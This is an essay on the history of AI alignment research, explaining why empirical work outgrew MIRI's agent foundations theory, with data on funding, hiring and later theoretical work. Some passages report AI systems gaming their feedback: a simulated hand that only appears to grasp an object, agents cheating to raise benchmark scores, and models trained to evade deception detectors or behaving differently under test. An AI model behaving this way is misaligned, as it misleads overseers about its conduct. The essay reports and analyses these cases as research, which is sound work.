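| Category | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental work on several topics | 190 |
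| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can do and tend to do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Theoretical AI safety research | 4 |
| All other categories | 98 |

Because each organisation has only one category, a theorist at Google DeepMind counts as "miscellaneous". The list also has no entry for the MIRI researchers who became independent in 2024. MIRI appears twice, as an agent foundations group of ten that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group of five. If MIRI had kept the first group, agent foundations would have had 18 people, so MIRI's decision accounts for part of the imbalance. But 18 out of 600 would still be only about 3%.

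Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey, divides the field by research agenda. The reviewers estimated that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on iterative alignment, by which they mean adjusting a language model by optimising its output. For most theoretical agendas they estimated between one and ten people. The upper ends of those estimates total 73, which may count some people twice. The reviewers gave no headcount for agent foundations but named eight people who work on it, including Demski.

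The two surveys differ most in how they count staff at the large AI companies. The LessWrong writer counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and found about 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Arb Research also included post-training teams, which turn a raw language model into a product that follows instructions. Ngo's doubt about whether human feedback is safety work applies to many of those 500 people. Theorists are a small minority in both surveys, but the size of the empirical majority depends on whether training a model to follow instructions counts as alignment research.

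Surveys like these probably miss theorists more often than experimenters. Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and used only public sources. On their *Methodology* page, they admit that they mostly capture problems "you can write a paper on already". A theorist who spends three years on a definition and publishes nothing would not appear. The reviewers also changed their categories from year to year, so their surveys are a poor guide to how theory's share has changed. They linked to about 200 items in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because they looked harder.

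### When the balance changed

Yearly headcounts are also unreliable for dating the change. The LessWrong writer assumed that every organisation had always been its 2025 size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The writer estimated about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, but agreed this was too high after a reader remembered at most 30. Founding years do not depend on this assumption, so the table below counts how many of the listed organisations existed when MIRI made each of its decisions.

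| By the end of | Organisations founded | Of these, agent foundations | MIRI's decision that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 2 | Began the engineering programme |
| 2020 | 16 | 2 | Declared the programme largely a failure |
| 2024 | 64 | 4 | Announced that policy came first, then parted with the agent foundations team |

The writer compiled the list in 2025 and recorded only three closures, all in 2024, so the list probably leaves out groups that closed earlier. A founding year is also only a rough guide to when safety work began, especially at a company like DeepMind. But these errors are too small to explain the jump after 2020. Most of the organisations that employ experimenters were founded after MIRI gave up its engineering programme and before it parted with its theorists. If a rival culture influenced MIRI's choices in 2017 and 2020, it did so through a few prominent laboratories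 and what people expected of neural networks, since the field had hardly begun to grow.

### From a list of problems to a product

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the agenda that MIRI had compared with its own. They described five problems, using the running example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or hide a mess instead of removing it. For each problem they suggested experiments that machine learning researchers could run with existing tools, so a researcher could work on AI safety without first accepting MIRI's picture of superintelligence.

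A year later Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an experiment on training a system when nobody can write down the goal. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked closer to the desired behaviour. One network learned to predict these choices and turned its predictions into a score. A second network controlled the robot and learned to get a high score while the person kept comparing new clips. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

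That year MIRI gave its progress on value specification the lowest mark on its scale. The backflip showed that developers could sometimes manage without a formal statement of human values, though it did not show how to write one. The same work also produced a clear failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object, because the people judging the clips could reward only what they saw. Experimenters now had a method to work with and a visible flaw in it to study.

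OpenAI's GPT-3 gave alignment researchers a much richer subject in 2020. It had learned to predict text and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, but it often failed to do what a user wanted. Researchers could now use ordinary language to study the gap between what a system can do and what it does on request, in a system that people found useful. MIRI declared its engineering programme a failure about seven months later.

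In 2021 former OpenAI staff started Anthropic. The LessWrong writer's list gives the same founding year for Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Some researchers pursued theory instead of experiments. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, founded the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. One critic who admired his earlier ideas was very sceptical of this work, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, hacks and intuition.

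In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train its products, first the language models it sold to developers and then, in November, ChatGPT. Companies now had a commercial reason to employ people who knew how to make a model do what its users asked. Arb Research found that post-training teams at most large laboratories do this work and that most of the industry pays for it.

By 2025 the reviewers listed 13 safety-related teams at Anthropic alone. Hubinger led the one that stress-tests the company's alignment methods. His move from MIRI is a weak example of conversion to empirical work, since he had already compared the wider field's alignment proposals there in 2020. But according to Arb Research, safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at each of the five large companies it compared.

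### How the lead maintains itself

According to a common account, empirical work keeps its lead because experiments produce visible results within months, and these lead to publications and then to jobs or grants. Successful researchers then train newcomers to do the same kind of work. This fits Frickel and Gross's view that movements need jobs, money and places to recruit, but the evidence for the account is uneven.

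Experimental work produces far more publications. The website for Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing what models can do and ten papers and posts under agent foundations. But the reviewers searched mainly for published work, and many more people do experiments, so the counts are weak evidence of how productive each researcher is.

Most of the jobs are also in empirical work. The three evaluation groups on the LessWrong writer's list, METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, all date from 2023 and together had about 100 staff two years later. This does not show that they hired people because of their publications. They may have grown because governments and companies wanted tests of dangerous models, which would have happened whatever the research community's habits.

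The claim that funders favour visible results is mostly an assertion. One participant in a discussion of the problem said that if good theoretical work looks like nothing for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund and hard to defend the decision. That is a plausible reason for funders to prefer experiments, but it doesn't show that they did. There is also some evidence against the claim. Arb Research counts three people working on the agenda behind infra-Bayesianism and names four funders for it: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA (a British government research agency), the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Funders may still support theory less than its supporters would like, but they have not refused it on principle.

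The role of training is easier to document, at least in single cases. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they did part of their experiment within the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a company's programme for new researchers contributed directly to empirical work. A physics doctoral student who wanted to contribute to alignment was willing to work for little money under someone with grand theoretical ambitions, but the only lead the student could find was to apply to MATS, and the student feared ending up on easy problems. This account suggests that there are few visible ways into theoretical work, though one student's impression can't show what MATS teaches.

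People also learn what counts as a useful result. In March 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop for more than 200 researchers, policymakers and others. According to FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued there that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how people train and use modern systems. He thought theory has most impact when it addresses topics practitioners care about, makes testable predictions, offers concrete solutions and allows for the cost of computing.

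Shah's advice is reasonable for anyone who wants experimenters to use a theorem. But logical induction would have failed that standard, since MIRI never expected machine learning researchers to use it. A newcomer who accepts the standard will choose different questions, even if nobody refuses to fund or publish theory.

### The case that experiments produce more

The simplest explanation for the lead of empirical research is that experiments work. A researcher who can measure a failure can try a fix, see whether the measurement improves, and try again. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents run this whole cycle.

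In April, Wen and colleagues reported that AI agents did better than human researchers on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their ideas. The weaker model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the experiment as a response to the worry that alignment research will not keep pace with AI systems that help to build their successors.

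Anthropic followed this in August with a broader test. The agents had to use further training to change a model's behavior without making it less capable. They worked on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A benchmark, or fixed set of test cases, gave the model a score for each failure. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raised the share of test cases in which a model was honest from 60% to 94% would close 85% of the gap.

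Anthropic reported that the agents improved the score on all ten failures without reducing the model's general ability. Because an agent optimizing a score might find a trick that works only on one test, the researchers also tried the best methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements persisted in all three cases.

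The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on seven of the ten failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the agents had tested and revised their methods many times, while the humans had each offered ideas once. The difference is better evidence for the value of repeated testing than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Anthropic develops the AI that did the research, so it has an interest in the result.

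The experiment supports the view that empirical work produces more, in the sense that a well-defined failure was overcome in a few rounds of measurement. It also suggests that empirical work's lead will grow, because agents can speed up research most easily where there is a score to raise. Agents could also help with mathematics, since a computer can check a proof. But in 2016 Taylor could not state precisely what would count as a solution to her problems, and an agent needs a precise statement before it can search for a proof.

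Aspects of the research that the score doesn't measure are harder to judge. Researchers who studied three runs of automated alignment research elsewhere found that each produced a couple of hundred code changes, full of jargon, which often left readers with mistaken impressions. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when they would. They also tended to misunderstand the purpose of the score. At the London workshop, Aleksandr Bowkis of the AI Security Institute warned of plausible but wrong results that neither people nor other agents would easily notice. These reports concern different systems from Anthropic's, whose additional tests guard against the crudest kind of cheating, but they show that a score can rise without matching progress on alignment.

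### The case that the field selects easy problems

John Wentworth, who works on theory, gives a very different explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most of the field works on easy problems, whether or not humanity needs to solve them to survive.

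His main argument concerns two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy research. Bob works on safety through debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. As this repeats with more newcomers, the field comes to consist mostly of people like Bob, even though neither of them made a mistake and nobody had to misjudge the importance of their work.

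Wentworth thinks companies select in a similar way. The head of an AI company might want to build powerful AI before anyone else and also need a safety strategy. One adviser believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. Another has views that can accommodate a race if interpreted loosely. The company adopts the second adviser's ideas, perhaps sincerely, and builds its safety team around them.

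Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers avoid hard problems when they see no way to begin. Someone working on latent knowledge may notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, much as the simulated hand fooled the camera. That would remove the feedback researchers normally use to improve a method. He thinks such a researcher will return to an easier question and justify the choice, for example by hoping that better near-term systems will solve the hard part. He blamed this on the recruiting of ordinary science students through effective altruism clubs at universities. He wanted people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community mostly separate from the existing field.

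Wentworth acknowledged that his argument about Alice and Bob would explain the dominance of empirical work even if that work were the right thing to do. Selection for easy problems does not show that those problems are unimportant. To support that claim he relied on earlier essays, including the one in which Soares went through other researchers' plans, and he declined to argue the point again. He also offered no data on who leaves the field or why. His essay therefore describes a possible mechanism, and only readers who already doubt the research will find it damning.

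Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that a partial method that looks shallow may be the beginning of the real solution. He compared alignment with the effort to make AI more capable. Many specialists in language had insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of understanding, so making them larger was not progress. They were largely wrong, even though most individual papers were poor and the important ones, including by Gao's account the first paper on GPT-3, attracted little notice.

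Wentworth answered that the trouble with alignment was that even its most popular work was bad. His test was whether a result would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed as a consequence. He thought most work on current language models would fail this test. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. MIRI's leaders similarly judged agent foundations too slow for the time available, although they never said how much more time would be enough.

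Researchers also disagree about how far to trust arguments they cannot test. One critic thought Wentworth far too confident that Bob had achieved nothing, since theoretical objections to debate or to eliciting latent knowledge are not proofs of impossibility, and a mixture of imperfect methods might still work. Another observed that agent foundations lacks reliable signs that a piece of mathematics will lead to anything useful, and that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality. If so, researchers have a reason to work on problems where they can test their ideas. Wentworth's side can reply that some tests are misleading, which is MIRI's argument about weak systems.

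A later reviewer wrote that Wentworth was mistaken about the technical background of people in MATS and that the field, including many agent foundations approaches, was growing each year. The reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible focus on problems people can solve. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised. He believes mathematical research on alignment is neglected and may be crucial, but he feared blanket dismissals like Wentworth's would make it harder to win support for it.

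Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist behind infra-Bayesianism, largely agreed with Wentworth but thought he had left out MIRI's role. She argued that because MIRI had been the main advocate of agent foundations, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed when it in effect declared defeat. Its extreme pessimism also discouraged people, because if MIRI was right then doom was certain, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else. Kosoy, whom MIRI had supported in the past, also criticised it for paying too little attention to earlier research and for poor organisation.

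Kosoy's account is one participant's interpretation, but it fits the dates. The number of organisations grew fastest after December 2020, when some readers took Soares's statement as a verdict on agent foundations. The success of language models would probably have drawn most newcomers to experiments anyway. If Kosoy is right, MIRI's retreat strengthened the empirical culture it is supposed to have lost to, and partly explains how large the field became.

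### What experiments have not settled

Iterative alignment, by far the largest kind of empirical work, rests on assumptions that its own results do not test. According to Arb Research's summary of the reasoning, these include that progress will be fairly smooth, that training will not produce a system with a hidden objective of its own, and that a model will not be able to deceive people skilfully the first time it tries. Repeatedly correcting a model's output may be enough if these assumptions hold, but otherwise the scores could keep improving while the underlying problem remains.

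Research presented at the London workshop shows how that could happen. Interpretability researchers have built detectors that look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity, which should be harder to fake than its words. An obvious next step is to train the model until the detector finds nothing. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind showed that this can backfire. The training rewards a model equally whether it stops deceiving people or the detector stops recognising its deception. Heimersheim also presented a classification of the ways models evade the detector.

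Experimenters discovered this, and they may find a training method that avoids it. Until they do, developers cannot trust a clean reading from a detector that they trained the model against. Theorists had predicted a similar difficulty.

Tests of behaviour have a related weakness, because a model may act differently when it can tell it is being tested. At the same workshop, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University proposed addressing this with an idea from game theory. A player with imperfect recall forgets its earlier moves, so it cannot always tell which of several similar points in the game it has reached. Conitzer wants to apply this idea to safety tests, so that a model cannot distinguish a test from real use and has to behave the same way in both.

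## Did money, recruits or recognition push MIRI out of research?

As experimental groups multiplied, MIRI could have lost donors or researchers to them, or lost the respect of people whose opinion mattered. These losses can explain its retreat from research only if they came before the decisions to retreat. MIRI said in December 2020 that its 2017 programme had largely failed, turned to policy in 2023 and parted with its theorists in June 2024.

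### Money

The table below shows MIRI's income, spending and net assets (what it owns minus what it owes), taken from its entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, in ProPublica's database of American non-profits' tax returns. The last column gives Open Philanthropy's support, as the two organisations announced it. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end | From Open Philanthropy |
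|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 1.25 |
| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | at least 2.3 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | about 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | none known |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | none known |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | none known |

MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020. Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth, even though it had strong reservations about the research when it made its first grant of $500,000. When it promised $3.75 million over three years in 2017, it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In 2019 it began setting the amount by averaging the votes of a committee of staff and outside advisers. According to MIRI (2019), the first grant set this way was $2.1 million over two years, which Open Philanthropy increased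 to $2.65 million that November.

The largest grant came in April 2020, when the same committee awarded $7.7 million over two years. MIRI (2020) expected this and the rest of the previous grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before. It had published the most detailed doubts about MIRI's mathematics, but it kept giving MIRI more money while experimenters were establishing their methods. The growth of the field had even helped MIRI in 2017 by making a large grant to it look less exceptional.

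One early sign of weaker support came in 2018, when MIRI raised 12% less than in 2017 and had 27% fewer new donors. But 42% of its 2017 contributions were in cryptocurrency, given near the top of the market, and MIRI regarded 2017 as an outlier.

Donors didn't punish MIRI for the failure of the 2017 programme either. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two large gifts in May, five months after Soares's statement. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The tax return for 2021 counts the whole gift, but MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it a year until 2025, when the last $5.6 million became available (MIRI 2021). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a surprise gift worth $4.4 million. Both donors had supported MIRI before, and both gave again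 after it had publicly said it was looking for a new plan.

Open Philanthropy's last known grant to MIRI ran out at the end of 2021, a year after MIRI decided to give up the programme, so the end of the grants cannot have caused that decision. Neither organisation seems to have explained publicly why no other grant followed. Open Philanthropy may have lost confidence after the programme failed, or MIRI may not have asked, since it had nearly $30 million and no new plan to show a funder. In June 2024, the month MIRI parted with its theorists, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants, would stop funding a handful of smaller areas. By then MIRI had already gone more than two years without a known Open Philanthropy grant.

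After 2021 MIRI drew on its reserves. Contributions fell to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. This decline looks more like a loss of support than any other part of the record does, but MIRI held no formal fundraiser in those years. It explained at the end of 2024 that it had not needed one, partly because of the gifts of 2020 and 2021 and partly because it had scaled back its alignment research. So the smaller research effort helps explain the low income. Nobody knows how much donors would have given if MIRI had asked them to pay for more theory.

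MIRI could probably have afforded to keep the agent foundations team. It began 2024 with net assets of $19.7 million. Even without the $5.6 million that it couldn't spend until 2025, this was enough for about two years. Garrabrant, who led the team, earned about $180,000 in 2023. The LessWrong survey of the field put the team at ten people. If all ten had earned that much, their salaries would have come to $1.8 million a year, about a quarter of what MIRI spent in 2023. This would have been a real burden on an organisation that was using up its savings and hiring for two new teams. But under fiscal sponsorship, which MIRI considered and rejected, the team would have been funded by its own donations.

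The turn to policy was also a financial risk. In December 2024 MIRI did not know how many donors to its alignment research would fund communication and governance work, and it warned that a poor response would force it to change its plans drastically. The first test was its December 2025 fundraiser, which had a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money.

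Early in 2026 MIRI received another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures. These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. Policy work therefore proved easy enough to fund, but MIRI did not know this when it chose that work about three years earlier. There is almost no financial evidence that a shortage of money drove MIRI out of research.

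### Recruits

MIRI found it harder to hire people than to raise money. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) expected to spend about $1.9 million that year, less than the $2.1 million to $2.5 million it had predicted, because more researchers than usual had left and the team had grown less than planned. MIRI also let its machine learning agenda lapse that year, but it did not connect this to the departures.

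MIRI now aimed to hire about ten research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. It had already hired the first two, one from Google and one who had been lead architect at a search start-up. By the time it reviewed 2018, it had added three more people, including Kmett, and thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of 2019. It is unclear whether MIRI ever reached ten, but the team did grow, since MIRI later said it was largest in 2020. Total non-executive salaries rose from $0.9 million in 2017 to $3.7 million in 2020, but headcount grew by a smaller factor, because MIRI also gave raises to people it had been paying well below market rates.

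Engineers were expensive because they had other offers. MIRI promised excellent applicants whatever salary they needed to work there. In 2019 it paid Kmett $429,000, more than three times what it paid Soares. It raised interns' wages in 2018 because it would otherwise have struggled to attract engineers. It hosted nine interns that year, wanted to hire three and had made formal offers to two when it published its review. MIRI did not name the competing employers, but few alignment organisations existed in 2018, so most of the competition probably came from ordinary technology companies.

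Some of the people MIRI trained did go to other safety groups. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists who were curious about alignment. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several went to other safety organisations. MIRI also paid two people to retrain for alignment work, and one of them became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that connects companies and researchers. MIRI did not count these people as losses, because it wanted more alignment research, whoever did it.

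Interest in the mathematics was growing in 2018. MIRI's summer fellows programme that year received more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017, and was more mathematical than the previous one. These figures predate GPT-3, so they are not evidence of what newcomers wanted after 2020. By then, however, MIRI was not trying to enlarge its agent foundations team, so it was not failing to compete for theorists.

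Two researchers who worked at MIRI in 2020 later became prominent in empirical work. Hubinger, who was still on MIRI's payroll in 2022, moved to Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood Research. They are the clearest cases of people moving from MIRI to the kind of work that supposedly displaced its research, but two cases are too few to show a general movement. MIRI did not say where the other staff leaving at the end of 2020 were going. It said they left because of the change of direction, and if so, their departure cannot have caused it.

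MIRI's theorists mostly stayed, and those best known for agent foundations work did not leave for laboratories that trained models. The tax returns list only the best-paid employees, so a missing name proves little. The 2023 return lists five research fellows paid about $180,000 or more each, including Garrabrant and Fallenstein. The 2024 return lists both again, together with Demski. Garrabrant and Demski left when MIRI decided to part with their team.

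### Recognition

MIRI continued to publish theory after 2017, though mostly for readers who already knew its work. Its review of 2018 lists about thirty pieces on agent foundations, most of them online posts. MIRI called these results "interesting (though not groundbreaking)", but alignment researchers valued them. Garrabrant, Demski or Kosoy won or shared first place in three of the four rounds of that year's AI Alignment Prize, a competition for alignment work.

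Academics outside the alignment community, including economists and logicians, accepted some of the work too. In 2018 MIRI presented logical induction at a workshop on economic theory, a natural audience for a result about markets and traders. In 2020 the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a paper by Kosoy and Appel on what it means for an algorithm to approximate an answer well. That year Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher with a MIRI affiliation, also worked with three DeepMind researchers on a closely related question, how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals.

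Soares complained that AI had no place to publish deconfusion. This was fair, because a referee can check a proof or an experiment much more easily than a gain in clarity. But the complaint is weak evidence that anyone excluded MIRI, which was keeping most of its work private and was not trying to influence the field. Showing that journals and conferences had shut MIRI out would require finding papers they rejected, and MIRI mentioned none in its 2018 and 2020 reviews.

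MIRI seems mainly to have withdrawn by choice, though outsiders' cool reception of its papers may have been one reason. Researchers who expect indifference may stop writing for outsiders, and their publication record then looks the same as if they had never cared about an audience. The cool reception could help explain why MIRI became more isolated after 2017, but not why its leaders lost hope in the research, since they judged the work by how much it improved their own understanding.

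Recognition did affect MIRI's strategy in 2023, when attention to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article drew MIRI towards policy. That attention had nothing to do with whether machine learning researchers respected MIRI's mathematics.

### Whose standard of proof?

MIRI could also have lost confidence in its research because its leaders had begun to judge it as experimenters would. Some of their language suggests this. In 2019 they were disappointed by the engineering programme's lack of concrete results, and in 2020 they praised the new arrangements outside Berkeley for "shorter feedback cycles".

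However, they wanted more progress "toward understanding how to align AGI-grade optimization", and better scores on an existing model would not have satisfied them. In the same report, MIRI explained why it liked frameworks such as Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. It thought research often stalls because people look at a problem in the wrong way or lack simple mathematics to test their intuitions. An experimenter would instead have asked what the frameworks predicted about a trained system.

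MIRI's refusal in 2020 to take up the approaches popular elsewhere is the clearest evidence that its leaders had not adopted the empirical standard. Otherwise, the failure of their own programme should have made those approaches more attractive. They judged projects by whether they had a real chance of affecting the first powerful AI systems, and they thought that most experimental work failed this test as well.

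Some of MIRI's staff were closer to the wider field. Hubinger compared 11 alignment proposals and assessed whether each could compete with ordinary methods in training cost and performance, which matter to a company with a product. Lisa, the employee who dissented from the 2024 strategy, wanted MIRI to do more empirical research. The leaders knew of this view and decided otherwise.

MIRI did not accept that standard from donors either. When it asked for money at the end of 2025, a reader wanted a list of past projects with their costs and results. Sabien replied that MIRI was looking for donors who would support unusual projects with a small chance of success, and that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less. This was one employee's answer, and it concerned policy as much as research, but it fits the way MIRI had treated outside judges since at least 2016.

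### Indirect pressure

The supply of workers probably influenced which kind of research MIRI expanded. Before 2017 it had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers. It then received far more money than it expected, and it could hire engineers much more easily than theorists. The engineering programme won out over theoretical work in the competition for people and attention within MIRI.

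That choice may have weakened the theorists' position later. When the engineering programme failed, Soares and Yudkowsky were already putting their main effort elsewhere, and agent foundations was a smaller activity that depended on their continued backing. The growth of the empirical field had little to do with this, since engineers were just as easy to find before most of the field's organisations existed.

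The field may have mattered more for what MIRI could do next. To rebuild a research team in 2021 or 2022, MIRI would have had to offer something that Anthropic, Redwood Research and other new groups did not. It had published nothing from the failed programme to show applicants, and it had no new plan. It never tried to recruit on that scale, so nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded.

Money made it easier for MIRI to stay in research. Sabien wrote that MIRI usually has a pool of money it can allocate fairly freely, and allies who will consider paying for particular projects if it runs short. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled in 2021, when its leaders had no research project they believed in, so they could afford to spend the next two years looking for one. An institute with smaller reserves might have had to take up research that more funders already understood.

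## What happened to agent foundations after it left MIRI?

The theorists who left MIRI in June 2024 could no longer rely on its reserves and had to find their own funding. The next two years are therefore a test of why agent foundations lost its place. If the cause lay within MIRI, they should have found support elsewhere and continued working on the same questions. If a rival culture was pushing their kind of work aside, they should have struggled to find funders or switched to experiments on trained models.

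### Looking for money

The former team, which included Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, did not move together to a new institute. Someone advising them thought fiscal sponsorship would work for most of them, but they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. A new group, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several of them and received fairly little, although AI took about 86% of the roughly $34 million in the fund's 2025 round, a larger share than in the past, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The researchers mostly kept applying for funding individually.

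Demski wrote publicly about his search for funding. In the summer of 2024 he applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports work on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him a preliminary $10,000 and then turned down his application. Months later he was still waiting for a definite answer from the Long-Term Future Fund. In August he appealed to readers in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, because he preferred to rely on people who already thought the work was important rather than regularly justify it in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of people at his highest level of support to make up a salary. The appeal brought in about $2,000 a month.

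He asked for $144,000 a year in *Understanding Trust*, his funding request on Manifund, a website that passes donations on to projects. This included $124,800 in salary, at 60% of the hourly rate he thought he could earn elsewhere, and $19,200 for health insurance. Before posting the request, he had found a private donor, from whom he expected about $100,000. Working out how to transfer the money took about six months and the help of lawyers. By January 2026, when he wrote *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he had money for 2025 and 2026 and was starting to raise it for 2027.

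Demski kept working, with a budget smaller than the salary MIRI had paid Garrabrant and help from a private donor after an established fund turned him down. The refusal alone does not show that the fund disliked theory. But Demski had worked on these questions for more than a decade and was one of the most widely read writers on LessWrong, so less prominent theorists may well have had a harder time.

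He went on with roughly what he had been doing, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised, rather than switching to the empirical approach. He expected to spend perhaps a third of his time applying his theory to language models. In January 2026 he also wrote up what he would study if he worked on such models directly, and found someone interested in trying some experiments.

Demski's main subject is still the problem of trusting a successor, where Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered the Löbian obstacle in 2013. He knows of nobody else from the earlier research who still works on it, which he thinks is partly because of timelines. He named slow progress as the biggest problem with the research, and wrote that work this abstract often takes decades to reach an application, which may be too late. MIRI's leaders had made a similar judgement and stopped sponsoring the team. Demski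 concluded that the problem was important enough to deserve more researchers, so he and MIRI's leaders disagreed less about the speed of the research than about the value of a small chance of success.

### Trust and concepts

Demski studies what he calls tiling. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them, and can rewrite itself, will never choose to change them. He wants the same mathematics to describe when people can justifiably trust an AI. It might also describe an AI that leaves human decisions alone because it has reason to trust the people making them, which would be a form of corrigibility.

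Updateless decision theory, an older theory, already has a simple tiling result. Under it, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, so it has no reason to change itself. But the proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what its future self will do, which Vingean reflection rules out. Demski hoped to remove that assumption by combining the theory with logical induction, for which Eisenstat had found a limited tiling result.

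Since leaving MIRI, Demski has published two papers on trust through ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. The first, which shares its title with his funding request, treats an agent's self-modifying actions as a separate class and assumes they always work as planned. In the second, "Communication & Trust", any action could disrupt the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a real agent's circuits can fail whatever it is doing, but Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement. Two of the four people he mentored through AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings newcomers into research projects, co-authored the first paper.

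Most of his hope now rests on Eisenstat's work, *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025). Information theory measures how short a description can be, but one usually has to unpack the shortest description completely before answering any question. Condensation instead measures how much one has to look up. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains this with an information desk whose clerks work from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook that has a matching tag. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics take 100 pages each, and both also need the same 50 pages on differential equations. If both notebooks include the equations, the clerk fetches 150 pages for one question and 300 for both. If one notebook holds everything, the clerk always fetches 250. If the equations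 have their own notebook, tagged with both questions, the clerk fetches 150 pages for one question and 250 for both, which matches or beats the alternatives. The best arrangement separates out what the two subjects share, which is roughly what a concept does.

Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements close enough to the best possible will contain approximately the same pieces. People who organise the same information well should therefore be able to translate between their concepts. This matters for alignment because a capable AI may come to describe the world in terms its designers never used, and a goal stated in the old terms may lose its meaning. Demski hopes the theory will help researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that survives such a change.

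The theory describes a best case that not all information allows, and its score ignores how much thinking the clerks have to do. Like logical induction, it is a standard for judging methods rather than a practical method. It has still spread faster than some of MIRI's earlier ideas. *Elementary Condensation* is an account by a reader who had come across the paper only the week before, and *A summary of Condensation* relates it to Wentworth's hypothesis that different minds will settle on the same natural concepts. *Research directions in condensation* cites further work from 2026 by other people. Nearly all of this discussion took place on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, so it shows interest only among people who already cared about such questions.

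### Places that do not ask for results

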